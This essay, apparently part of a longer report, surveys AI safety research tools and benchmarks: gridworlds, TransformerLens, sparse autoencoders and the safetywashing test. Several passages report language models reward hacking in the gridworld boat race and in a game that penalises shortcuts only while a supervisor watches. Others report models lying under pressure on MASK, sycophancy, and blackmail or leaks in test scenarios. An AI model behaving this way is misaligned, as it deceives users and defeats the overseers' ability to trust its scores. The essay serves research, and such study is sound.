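The case that the gridworlds changed the direction of AI safety research is weak, because the shift towards experiments that the DeepMind researchers wanted to encourage had already begun. When DeepMind released the gridworlds, Leike, Krakovna and Orseau (2017) wrote in *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments* that most technical safety research had been theoretical. They also said they were building on a recent shift towards experiments, and pointed to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

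Safe reinforcement learning was also an established subject. Javier García and Fernando Fernández had published a survey of it in 2015, and the mathematics of cost limits dates from the 1990s. Safety Gym gave researchers in the field common tasks and made their results comparable, which probably increased the volume of work. There seems to be no study of what its users had worked on before, so we don't know how many came from other topics.

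Meanwhile, much of AI safety research turned to language models, for which researchers built separate benchmarks. Ray and colleagues had expected simulators to be too crude for problems such as interaction between people and AI, so that developers would have to train agents in the real world, where mistakes could hurt people. This was a sensible expectation in 2019, when systems trained with reinforcement learning had recently beaten top players at Go and StarCraft. But developers first trained language models on text people had already written. The models could learn a great deal that way without trying anything dangerous, so safe exploration became less pressing for the most capable systems.

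Tomilin and colleagues now justify their benchmark by pointing to the needs of robotics and self-driving cars. Those are good reasons, and robots may yet make safe exploration urgent again. But Leike and colleagues chose their problems with very powerful general AI in mind, and most later benchmarks serve a narrower purpose. Ji and colleagues do cite studies that used safe reinforcement learning methods to make language models less toxic.

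A team building a tool today faces the same risk. It has to make assumptions about future AI systems, and the more closely the tool fits current systems, the less useful it will be if those assumptions are wrong. Safety Gym's tasks needed a body, sensors and a physics simulator. Peking University's programmers could replace the outdated package, but no repair would have made the tasks suitable for testing chatbots.

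### What carried over to language models

The ideas have lasted better than the software. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still uses the categories of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) to introduce the subject. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) also starts from the 2016 definitions and matches three of the five problems with real deployments, but it finds that the framework missed important parts of what had gone wrong.

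The gap between reward and intended performance has become more relevant now that developers use reinforcement learning to improve language models' reasoning and coding. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave the gridworlds to language models as text. In the boat race, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini ended up stepping back and forth between two cells, much as A2C and Rainbow had done nine years earlier. It continued even though its written reasoning referred to the oscillation.

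The instructions did not describe the goal or the rewards, so some of the bad scores may reflect confusion about the aim of the game. When Çağatan and Zhao told one version of the Chinese model Qwen3 to complete laps, its average score rose from −9 to 22, out of a possible 45 or so.

Their training experiments are better evidence. They took four smaller Qwen models, which did badly on both scores at first, and trained them on the visible reward. In the boat race, the two largest ended with a reward of about 22 and hidden performance near zero. A similar gap appeared in a game where the agent loses points for taking a shortcut only when a supervisor is present. Prompts that encouraged exploration delayed the gap in that game but did not prevent it. Çağatan and Zhao have not shown that the same happens with agents that write code or use other software, and they name this as an important next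 step.

They also found a misleadingly good score in a game that tests whether an agent will accept being switched off. A tile on the agent's path has a 50% chance of freezing it, and a button elsewhere disables the tile. Another version of Qwen3 got a near-perfect score by leaving the button alone, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile for an object to collect. The hidden score is based on what an agent does, so an agent that misunderstands the game can score as well as one that accepts being switched off. This problem of construct validity would have been easy to miss with A2C or Rainbow, which produce no written reasoning.

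The idea behind these experiments came partly from earlier work. Amodei and colleagues had described reward hacking a year before DeepMind released the games, and the boat race copies a fault that OpenAI had already reported in an agent playing the video game CoastRunners. DeepMind contributed an easy way to measure the gap, using two scores from the same run. The games were also easy to reuse because the software can draw each grid in keyboard characters, which a language model can read.

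## TransformerLens: software for studying the inside of language models

The gridworlds score an agent's behaviour without showing the reasons for it. Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal computations. Neel Nanda, who worked on it at the AI company Anthropic, compares it to working back from a finished computer program to its source code. In an interview with AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI safety research, he said people may soon struggle to tell whether a capable system behaves well because it shares their aims or because it has learned to deceive them. He would like them to be able to check by examining the system's internal computations.

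When Nanda left Anthropic to do independent research, he lost access to Garcon, the company's in-house tool for inspecting and altering large models. There was good free software for training and running language models, but very little for studying their internals. In 2022 he wrote TransformerLens, a free library that borrowed its main features from Garcon. He explains in its documentation that the state of open tools had left him "extremely frustrated", and that he wanted people without a company's infrastructure to be able to join the field.

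A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. TransformerLens loads a model, saves (caches) its activations while it runs on some text, and lets the user change them through hooks. A hook is a function that runs at a particular point inside the model and can replace the activations there.

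The *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* starts with a simple case, switching off one attention head in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer language model. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Without this head, the model's loss (a measure of how badly it predicts the next token) rises from 3.999 to 5.453 on the test sentence, so the model had evidently been relying on the head.

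### An activation-patching experiment

Activation patching is a way to find out which activations carry a particular piece of information. The researcher runs a model on two prompts that differ in one detail, copies an activation from the first run into the second, and sees whether the answer changes. The notebook credits the technique to Kevin Meng and David Bau, so it did not originate with the library. It goes through this example:

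1. The "clean" prompt begins "After John and Mary went to the store" and ends "Mary gave a bottle of milk to". The sensible next word is "John". The model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the researcher subtracts Mary's logit from John's. The difference is 4.276, which means that the model considers John about 72 times as likely as Mary (e^4.276 ≈ 72). The library saves all the activations from this run.
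2. The "corrupted" prompt is identical except that John gives the milk, so the answer should be "Mary". The difference is now −2.738, which makes Mary about 15 times as likely as John.
3. The researcher runs the corrupted prompt again. This time a hook overwrites the activation at one layer and one token with the saved activation from the clean run. The model finishes its run and produces a new logit difference.
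4. The researcher works out how much of the gap between the two original answers the patch has closed:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{patched difference} - (-2.738)}{4.276 - (-2.738)}$$

If the patched difference is 2.873, the share is 5.611 / 7.014, or 80%, so this one activation carries most of the information that separates the two prompts. A share near zero would mean the information is somewhere else.

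5. A loop repeats steps 3 and 4 for every layer and token. With 12 layers and 17 tokens, including a marker at the start, that takes 204 runs.

In the early layers, only the second mention of a name matters, as expected, since it is the only token that differs. At layers 7 and 8 the information moves to the last token, where the model makes its prediction. A longer walk-through, TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, uses eight prompts and patches individual attention heads. It finds a few early heads that seem to detect the repeated name, some middle heads that move this information to the end of the sentence, and late heads that copy the other name into the answer. The demo states that it sacrifices some rigour. It is a quick version of work by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which had traced the whole mechanism to 26 heads in seven categories.

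PyTorch, which most of this software is built on, has its own hooks, but they attach to whole layers rather than to each activation inside a layer. If someone forgets to remove a hook, it also keeps altering later runs. Different families of models arrange their code differently, so a researcher who changed models had to find each activation again. TransformerLens gives the activations standard names and normally removes temporary hooks after each run. Saving the clean run takes one line of code, and the patch takes three. The researcher still has to choose two prompts that isolate the right detail and work out what the results mean.

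### Users and maintainers

The broadest figure on adoption comes from a commenter on Manifund, a website where donors fund charitable projects, who counted more than 500 public code repositories that depended on the library. These included some from Meta, Redwood Research and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. The count shows wide use, but it doesn't measure how much research resulted, because a repository can be anything from a major research project to a weekend exercise.

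The library's gallery lists eight pieces of research that used it. Nanda was an author of five, including work on how a small network learns arithmetic and on whether a model trained on the board game Othello keeps track of the board. The other three suggest that people beyond his immediate collaborators have used it. So does a tutorial from EleutherAI, an open research group, which adapted Nanda's notebook to study a model before and after training on human feedback.

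TransformerLens may matter more for its use in teaching. ARENA, a course for people who want to become AI safety research engineers, uses it throughout its interpretability exercises. Callum McDougall, who wrote the exercises, said on Manifund that the library had been "invaluable to the creation of ARENA". Because students learn the subject and the tool together, it is hard to say how many would have learned the subject without the tool.

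The number of supported models is a poor measure of adoption. An early version supported just over 40 models, and version 2 supported about 200. Version 3, released in April 2026, supports about 9,000, mostly because of a design change. Earlier versions rebuilt each type of model inside the library, so adding a new type took a lot of work. Version 3 wraps existing code from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, and uses one adapter for all models of the same type. Larson (2026) admitted in *TransformerLens 3.0* that support for new models had lagged behind the field and that requests for particular models had piled up.

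Jonah Larson is the library's third main maintainer, after Nanda and Bryce Meyer. Meyer, a software engineer, introduced himself to users in *TransformerLens 2.0* after Nanda moved on to other work. To build version 3, Meyer asked donors on Manifund for $10,000 for two months of his own work and $3,000 for a colleague he was mentoring. Raising the full $30,000 would keep the library going for the rest of 2025. Nanda, who had suggested that Meyer apply, paid for the first two months and disclosed that the work would help several of his own projects. Meyer later reported that he had funding for full-time development until the end of the year. By February 2026 he needed to step back, and Larson took over.

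These are small sums for software that hundreds of projects depend on. OpenAI had far more money and still let Safety Gym go out of date. TransformerLens lasted because two engineers were willing to maintain it and donors paid for at least some of their time.

### What else arrived with the library

Nanda released the library as part of a larger effort to bring people into the field. By February 2023 he could offer AXRP's listeners a guide to getting started, a glossary, videos of him talking through papers, and a list of 200 open problems, and he was also mentoring research projects. The open problems were specific. For example, he knew of three well-understood mechanisms in real language models and wanted at least 20.

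This closely resembles the "standardized package" that Fujimura described in cancer research, with techniques, a theory and a supply of doable problems. Anthropic's papers provided much of the theory. One described induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence it has already seen. If "Alex Hart" appears early in a text and "Alex" appears again, an induction head helps the model predict "Hart".

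A tutorial StefanHex wrote in the winter of 2022–23, during a mentoring programme for new safety researchers, shows how hard it is to separate these influences. It is meant to get readers doing practical research in a weekend with a free online account. In it, StefanHex uses TransformerLens to patch activations, refers readers to Nanda's guide for background and finds an induction circuit like those in Anthropic's work. TransformerLens clearly made the work easier, but we can't tell from the tutorial whether StefanHex would have chosen another subject without the library.

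Persuasive results, rather than tools, seem to have drawn Nanda himself into the field. He told AXRP that he had thought of neural networks as an inscrutable mess until he saw work by Chris Olah and others at OpenAI, who had explained individual neurons in image models and then replaced some of them with hand-written versions. He expected the approach to fail on language models and was surprised again when it worked.

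Other software would also have met some of the demand. Bau released baukit, a smaller set of utilities for the same kind of experiment, in 2022, and other libraries followed. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), published in January 2025, had authors from more than a dozen organisations, so the field had spread well beyond Anthropic by then. Some of that spread is probably due to TransformerLens, especially among people without access to a large company's software. This would fit the Kinect study, in which outsiders changed most. But no one seems to have compared what users worked on before and after they adopted the library. There is good evidence that the volume of interpretability research increased, but the evidence that people left other questions for it is mostly anecdotal.

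### Small models and public money

According to the library's early documentation, newcomers could work on many important problems using a small model in a free online notebook. This was true of many problems on Nanda's list, but the early tools may also have kept researchers on models too weak to be worth worrying about.

In *NNsight and NDIF* (2024), Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues recorded the largest open model studied in each of 184 interpretability papers. Of the papers since February 2023, 60.6% used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where random guessing scores 25%, even though much better open models had become available. They suspect that engineering difficulties kept researchers from using the better models, and Larson's admission about slow model support fits that explanation.

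The amount of computing required probably mattered more. A model with 530 billion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) needs about a terabyte of memory on graphics chips, spread over several machines, before anyone can begin an experiment. Patching multiplies the computation because each activation needs its own run. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda described a shortcut he had worked on at Anthropic. It uses calculus to estimate the effect of every patch from two forward runs and one backward pass. On GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers, he estimated it could be 30,000 times faster than patching every head at every token of a 100-token prompt. The shortcut's results are rough, so he recommended checking the most interesting ones with real patches.

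Some researchers also preferred small models. They had already learned something about larger models from small ones, because induction heads were first found in two-layer models and then in every larger model that Anthropic's team examined, up to about 13 billion parameters. Nanda also had a safety reason. He worried most that explaining the most advanced models would help companies improve them, and he was more relaxed about publishing work on small ones. The survey by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues does not report which library each paper used, so it cannot show how much TransformerLens contributed.

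Their own solution, a library called NNsight, separates the experiment from the computer that runs the model. A researcher writes ordinary PyTorch code, which NNsight records as a graph of the activations to read and the changes to make. NNsight then sends the graph to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a computing service that keeps large models loaded. NDIF combines the graph with the model's own computation and returns the results the researcher asked for. Many people can share one copy of a model because nobody's changes to it are permanent.

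For models with 3 billion parameters or more, patching through NDIF was faster than running the same experiment on a dedicated machine. The choice of library made little difference to speed. On an 8-billion-parameter model, NNsight, TransformerLens, baukit and a fourth library each took about a third of a second to patch a batch of 32 examples. NDIF's main advantage is access to hardware. Its *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists a 405-billion-parameter model, which few universities could run themselves.

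The US National Science Foundation (NSF) gave Northeastern University $9 million for the project, 300 times what Meyer was seeking for TransformerLens. Open Philanthropy also supported several members of the team. NSF wanted academics to be able to study large models from the inside, and hoped for benefits in medicine and the social sciences. A safety researcher who needs expensive infrastructure may therefore benefit from building something other scientists also want, although a general service is harder to direct towards one safety question.

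NDIF can't give researchers access to the insides of closed models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude unless the companies cooperate. There also doesn't seem to be a later survey showing whether researchers have moved to larger models because of NDIF.

### Do easy tools make everyone do the same thing?

When a library makes one experiment very easy, people may run it even when another would suit their question better. TransformerLens makes it easy to patch one activation at a time, but some effects appear only when several components change together. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) analyses this weakness of single-component patching mathematically. For one class of possible explanations, the method misses 30% of the dimensions along which the explanations can differ when two components are involved, and 71.4% when five are. In the cases the paper tested,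 it never missed everything, but a researcher who relies on it alone may draw too strong a conclusion. TransformerLens can also patch several components at once, so the problem comes from researchers' habits rather than the software.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a more serious example. A single number inside a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. An SAE is a second, simpler network that tries to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. If x is the activation, the SAE learns directions d and strengths f such that

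$$x \approx \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i, \qquad \text{by minimising}\quad \Big\lVert x - \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i(x)|$$

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction of the activation. The second penalises using many dictionary items at once, and λ sets the balance between the two. Other versions enforce this sparsity in other ways. Researchers hope that each item, called a latent, will match a concept a person can name, such as "cake" or "French text". Some also hoped to list every concept a model might be using, including dangerous ones that nobody had thought to look for.

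Several free tools support the method. SAELens, by Joseph Bloom, is a library for working with SAEs. TransformerLens briefly had similar features, but Meyer removed them in version 2 and directed users to SAELens. Neuronpedia is a website where anyone can type a sentence and see which latents activate. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large collection of trained SAEs that others could use instead of training their own. In 2025, Anthropic released circuit-tracer, which uses a related method to draw graphs of how a model gets from a prompt to its answer. Two participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme built it with mentors from the company, and Neuronpedia displays the graphs.

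In 2025, after much of this investment, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results from a test of SAEs. Smith, Rajamanoharan, McDougall, Nanda and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs really found a model's concepts, they should already help with some practical task. They tested whether SAEs could help detect when a chatbot's user was asking for something harmful, even if the request contained a jailbreak, a piece of text meant to get past the model's safeguards. The jailbreaks in the main test did not appear in the training data. The team also disguised the examples, for instance by taking harmful requests and asking the model only to repeat them in capital letters.

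The baseline was a linear probe, a very simple classifier that multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. It was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar jailbreaks. A probe limited to one SAE latent could not fit its training examples. One with about 20 latents could, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar cases. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse when it was given the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation, which suggests that the SAE had lost relevant information.

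The SAEs did help the team notice accidental formatting differences between its harmful and harmless examples. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, got similar results with simpler methods when they looked for such flaws. They also found that apparent advantages of SAEs disappeared when they put more effort into the alternatives. The two studies are not fully independent, since Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan co-wrote both.

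Smith and colleagues gave basic research on SAEs lower priority and turned to other subjects, including models deliberately trained to deceive. They kept using SAEs as one tool among several, and speculated that the field was "somewhat over invested" in them.

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, disputed part of the reasoning. He argued that even an SAE that broke activations down perfectly into human concepts might not produce a better classifier. He thought the experiment really tested whether classifiers handle unfamiliar cases better when they rely on only a few concepts, and he found the arguments for expecting this somewhat weak. He also thought some of the failures should count against interpretability in general, since a linear probe can detect harmful requests without explaining anything. He thought a better use of SAEs would be to let a person remove an unwanted concept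 for which no labelled data exist. In earlier work he had used them to stop a classifier from relying on gender when it guessed people's occupations. He conceded that deleting gendered words had since proved to work well on that task, but he still thought the SAE approach might work on harder problems.

The DeepMind side replied that it had changed its mind because of several failed applications and a growing list of technical faults, as well as this one test. Marks is right that the harmful-request test is weak evidence about whether SAEs find real concepts, but the reply is fair, because advocates had hoped for large practical gains and convincing examples should have been easier to find by then. By the end of the exchange, both sides could accept that SAEs group activations in a useful way but may not find the concepts that the model itself uses.

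Later evidence also counts against the more ambitious hope. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, tested whether SAEs could recover the known features used to build artificial data. Three of the four leading designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but found only 7–9% of the true features. In 2026, SAEs are still useful for exploring a model and suggesting hypotheses, but researchers need other methods to check the results.

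It is hard to blame the free tools for the earlier enthusiasm. Smith and colleagues attributed the heavy investment to the hope that SAEs would transform the rest of interpretability. Tools such as Gemma Scope and SAELens must have made it easier to act on that hope, and they gave newcomers an obvious place to start. But DeepMind's team used Gemma Scope in the test that produced unfavorable results for SAEs, so shared tools also helped researchers find the method's faults.

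The scoring may have done more harm. Researchers could easily measure how well a new SAE design balanced accurate reconstruction against the number of active latents, and they put a lot of effort into improving that balance. Smith and colleagues urged them to do much less of this and to study what limits SAEs on practical tasks. The artificial-data results support this advice by showing that an SAE can reconstruct activations quite well and still miss nearly all the features researchers want it to find.

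## Safety benchmarks and the test for safetywashing

Researchers' readiness to chase a score shaped work on sparse autoencoders, and it might also help someone who wants to redirect research. If people in machine learning will work hard to improve any score their field respects, a benchmark for a neglected safety problem could attract researchers whom no argument about AI risk would persuade.

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, made this case with Thomas Woodside in 2022. They described machine learning as closer to engineering than to mathematics, because researchers try many ideas and keep the ones that work. With a metric, researchers can see which ideas work, compare rival methods and detect small gains that add up over time. Defining a good metric is therefore the first step in opening up a new problem. By Hendrycks's count, about 2% of the papers at NeurIPS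 2021, a leading conference, were related to safety. Many researchers dismissed talk of superintelligence as science fiction, but working on a benchmark didn't require them to have a view on superintelligence.

Hendrycks and Woodside also expected datasets to outlast methods. When most of the field adopts a new technique, most work on older techniques becomes irrelevant, but people can still run new systems on old data. The gridworlds fit this prediction, since researchers later ran language models on them, but Safety Gym's tasks do not.

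Duan (2022), in *Race to the Top*, made a similar case and added that competition over scores crosses borders, so a benchmark could also draw in researchers in China. But Duan conceded that a benchmark alone will not convince anyone that its subject matters. It helps most when a group of researchers already considers a problem important but has only anecdotes to work with. This seriously limits what a benchmark can do for someone whose chosen problem has no such group yet.

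Mainstream machine learning provides the best evidence that benchmarks attract effort. ImageNet, a test of recognising objects in photographs, was central to progress in image recognition for most of the 2010s. According to an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, more than 15,000 papers have reported results on CIFAR-10, a smaller test with tiny pictures of things like frogs and trucks. Models that ranked high on ImageNet also tended to rank high on other image datasets, so competing on one test produced progress elsewhere. But companies and universities already wanted computers to recognise images, just as DARPA's contestants already wanted computers to recognise speech. The contests changed how people pursued those goals, but they are weaker evidence that a benchmark can make people adopt a new goal.

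### How the test works

Even a popular safety benchmark may not lead to safety research. Suppose a model has to judge whether everyday actions are wrong. A larger model will understand the questions better and score higher, even though nobody has worked on its behaviour. A company could then present the larger model as safer, which is safetywashing. Researchers who tried to raise the score would be doing capabilities research, even if they called it safety research.

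Ren, Basart, Hendrycks and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Safetywashing* a four-step test to detect such benchmarks.

1. Collect the scores of many models on several capability benchmarks. The team used 12, including MMLU and a set of school maths problems.
2. Rescale each benchmark so that its scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Otherwise, a benchmark with widely spread scores would count for more.
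3. Find the first principal component. This is the set of weights, one for each benchmark, that makes the models' weighted totals differ as much as possible. If z is model i's rescaled score on benchmark j and w is the weight of that benchmark, the model's capabilities score is

$$\text{capabilities score}_i = \sum_j w_j\, z_{ij}$$

4. Rank the models by capabilities score and again by their score on a safety benchmark, where higher must mean safer. Then compute the Spearman correlation, which measures how well the two rankings agree. If there are n models with no ties, and d is the difference between a model's two ranks, the correlation is

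$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Here are five invented models with two invented safety tests. Rank 1 is the lowest score.

| Model | Capabilities score (rank) | Honesty test (rank) | Jailbreak resistance (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −5 (1) | 40 (1) | 60 (3) |
| B | −1 (2) | 55 (3) | 80 (5) |
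| C | 0 (3) | 50 (2) | 50 (1) |
| D | 2 (4) | 70 (4) | 70 (4) |
| E | 4 (5) | 80 (5) | 55 (2) |

On the honesty test, only B and C change places. The squared differences add up to 0 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. On the jailbreak test, the squared differences add up to 4 + 9 + 4 + 0 + 9 = 26, so the correlation is 1 − 156/120 = −0.3. Of the two, only the honesty test looks like a capability test with a different name.

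Five models are far too few to support a conclusion. If the honesty scores were in random order, the correlation would still reach 0.9 about once in 24 tries. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where a small sample misled researchers. Scores on two tests of AI agents' safety had a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, suggesting that models that did better on one test did worse on the other, but the correlation was +0.02 across 18 models.

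### The results in 2024

Ren and colleagues tested 27 base models, which had only learned to predict text, and 26 chat models, which had further training to follow instructions. The capabilities score accounted for 78.3% of the variation in the base models' benchmark results and 70.8% of the variation in the chat models'. The team wrote correlations as percentages, so 0.9 would be 90%, and counted anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the chat models' scores on pairs of capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5%. These are some of the results for chat models.

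| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation, as graded by a language model | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Which of two anonymous models users prefer | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating people alike whatever their age, gender or race | 33.2% |
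| Human jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite jailbreaks that people wrote | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Ethical behaviour in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with models' general capabilities. These benchmarks included ETHICS, which Hendrycks, a member of the team, had helped create.

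Many people in the industry treated MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena as measures of alignment, meaning how well a system does what people want. But people prefer clever assistants, so more capable models do better on both. Training compute predicted a model's MT-Bench rank about as well as its capabilities score did. A negative correlation between capabilities and safety scores means that a problem got worse as models improved. For example, more capable chat models were more sycophantic and had more knowledge of weapons.

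The choice of scoring rule can decide whether a benchmark measures safety or capability. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, where lower is better. If c is the model's stated confidence and p is the share of its answers at that confidence that are correct, the score has two parts:

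$$\text{Brier score} = \mathbb{E}\big[(p-c)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[p(1-p)\big]$$

A model that always reports 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that always reports 90% and is right 90% of the time. The calibration part of the Brier score is therefore zero for both. The other part is 0.24 for the weaker model and 0.09 for the stronger one, so the stronger model gets a better score only because it is more accurate. Across chat models, good Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. The correlation was only 20.1% when Ren and colleagues scored the same answers using just the square root of the calibration part. A benchmark builder can make this kind of correction with little effort before release.

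### What a correlation cannot settle

A low correlation does not make a benchmark good, as Ren and colleagues say. A test that gave models random scores would have a correlation near zero. A less obvious example is R-Judge, one of the benchmarks in Wang and colleagues' study, in which models judge whether stored records of an AI agent's actions are safe or unsafe. One possible score is the share of safe records that a model calls safe. Across 20 models, this score had a correlation of only 0.16 with MMLU, but a program that called every record safe would get full marks.

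R-Judge's official score has the opposite fault. It is the harmonic mean of the share of unsafe records that a model flags and the share of its warnings that are correct. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" flags all of them, and 52.7% of its warnings are correct. Its score is 2 × 0.527 / 1.527 = 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues scored.

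A property can correlate highly with capabilities and still be important. For example, the most truthful of 26 models may still be too unreliable for a hospital. Ren and colleagues argue that if truthfulness improves as models grow, safety researchers may do more good by working on problems that growth will not solve. This is a sensible way to divide effort, but it assumes that the trend will continue and that truthfulness will improve soon enough.

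Company resources could also explain part of the correlation. A rich company can afford both a larger model and more safety training, so model size and safety training would rise together even if size didn't improve safety. Base models offer a partial check because they haven't had the later training. TruthfulQA's correlation among them was still 69.7%, so company resources probably don't explain most of the correlation.

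A benchmark that doesn't help compare companies may still help compare safety methods on a single model. Ren and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt that people will limit such benchmarks to that use. They point to early research on whether image classifiers still work on blurred or noisy pictures. Its metrics adjusted for each classifier's general ability, but later researchers drifted to simpler scores that did not.

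Ren and colleagues are less convincing on scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems whose work people can't easily check. Some of this research uses GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. GPQA's correlation with capabilities is 77.7%, which they take as a sign that the area is prone to safetywashing. But GPQA's creators wanted hard questions so that others could study how human experts might get truthful answers from a system that knows more than they do. Such a study measures how well the experts do, whereas the correlation uses the model's unaided score. Ren and colleagues reply that many methods from this area end up making models better at answering questions, which may be true, but the correlation doesn't show it.

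### Newer models and newer benchmarks

The 2024 percentages describe models that developers have since replaced. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 26 models released since October 2024 separately. Scores on benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated slightly more strongly with capabilities than with other kinds of safety benchmark, counting positive and negative correlations alike. The average difference was only 0.04 for all models and 0.06 for the newer ones. Ren and colleagues' general warning therefore still applies, but the tendency is weak across these four subjects, so each benchmark still has to be checked individually.

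Desai and colleagues also found that safety benchmarks on the same subject often ranked models differently. Whether a language model graded the answers was a better predictor of how similar two benchmarks were than their subject was. This is a problem for anyone setting a target for a field, because improving a model's ranking on one honesty or bias benchmark may not improve it on another. The differences do not prove that the benchmarks are badly made, since safety may consist of many separate things, and a model can be good at some and bad at others.

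For AI agents, the correlation between capabilities and safety depends on which behavior is measured and which models are included. In Wang and colleagues' study, knowledge scores correlated at +0.60 with success at customer-service tasks across 20 models. Across 21 models, they correlated at −0.44 with refraining from blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, so more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse. When Wang and colleagues expanded the group to 40 models, the second correlation shrank to −0.16, though the uncertainty was large enough that the change may be chance. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose to use dangerous capabilities, had a correlation of about 0.10 with users' ratings of the same models. These results give little reason to expect that better models will be safer by default.

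The safetywashing test seems to have affected how some people build benchmarks. Ren and colleagues asked that every new safety benchmark report its correlation with capabilities, and *PropensityBench* did something close to that. Six members of the *Safetywashing* team also worked on a new benchmark of honesty, *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025). TruthfulQA marks a model down for a false statement even if the model made a mistake. MASK first uses questions to find out what a model believes, then puts it under pressure to say something else, for example with company instructions that encourage it to mislead a customer. Only a statement that contradicts the model's belief counts as a lie. Larger models were more accurate on MASK but no more honest.

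Researchers have since used MASK to develop safety methods. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) used it to evaluate a technique for adjusting a model's internal activations to make it more honest. Hendrycks and Woodside had hoped benchmarks would inspire this kind of follow-up work. One paper can't show that MASK drew researchers to the subject, since they may already have been studying honesty and needed a way to measure it.

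A small team can now run a rough version of these checks itself. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours of computing on high-end graphics chips and published the models' answers and scores. Someone building a new benchmark could run it on some of the same models and see which existing benchmarks it resembles.

### What the benchmarks cover and who uses them

Benchmarks can direct people towards neglected problems only if someone builds them for those problems. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 170 (81%) covered only risks that people already understood, using prompts fixed in advance. Another 33 tested for new forms of familiar risks, and only two had designs that could reveal a danger nobody had predicted. The team sorted the benchmarks by hand and warns that the counts indicate trends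 rather than exact shares. Even so, the imbalance is large enough to suggest that most safety benchmarks add to work on established questions.

Yu and colleagues also found that 79% of the benchmarks relied mainly or entirely on the share of responses that passed or failed. Only 36 distinguished between more and less serious harms, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale. A pass rate is also hard to translate into harm, because some requests are much more common than others. Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, refused 97.8% of one benchmark's requests about self-harm and 95.1% of its requests for hateful material. In a large collection of real conversations, about 0.05% of requests were about self-harm and 0.14% were for hateful material. Multiplying each failure rate by the frequency of those requests gives about 11 failures per million requests for self-harm and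 69 for hate, a sixfold difference, although the refusal rates were less than three percentage points apart. The calculation assumes that real requests are as hard to refuse as the benchmark's, which is probably not exactly true.

The five safety benchmark developers interviewed for *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang et al., 2026) often did not know whether others had adopted their benchmarks. Four worked in industry and one at a university, and each interview lasted about an hour. One developer had put his benchmark on Hugging Face, presented it at a conference and talked to people, but still said, "We didn't really know how our benchmark was being used". He had planned to keep improving it but lost the incentive when he heard so little back. Only one of the five regularly updated a benchmark after publication.

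The interviewees from industry did not rely on published benchmarks for their companies' safety decisions. They used internal tests based on user logs, user feedback and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. They could revise these tests whenever the product or its users changed. One interviewee thought companies often developed safety benchmarks for publicity.

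Five interviews can show that these things happen but not how often. Li and colleagues recruited mostly through their own contacts and social media, and someone whose benchmark is heavily used might have described a different experience. But the interviews agree with earlier ones by Amelia Hardy and colleagues, in which practitioners who might use benchmarks often considered them insufficient for making decisions.

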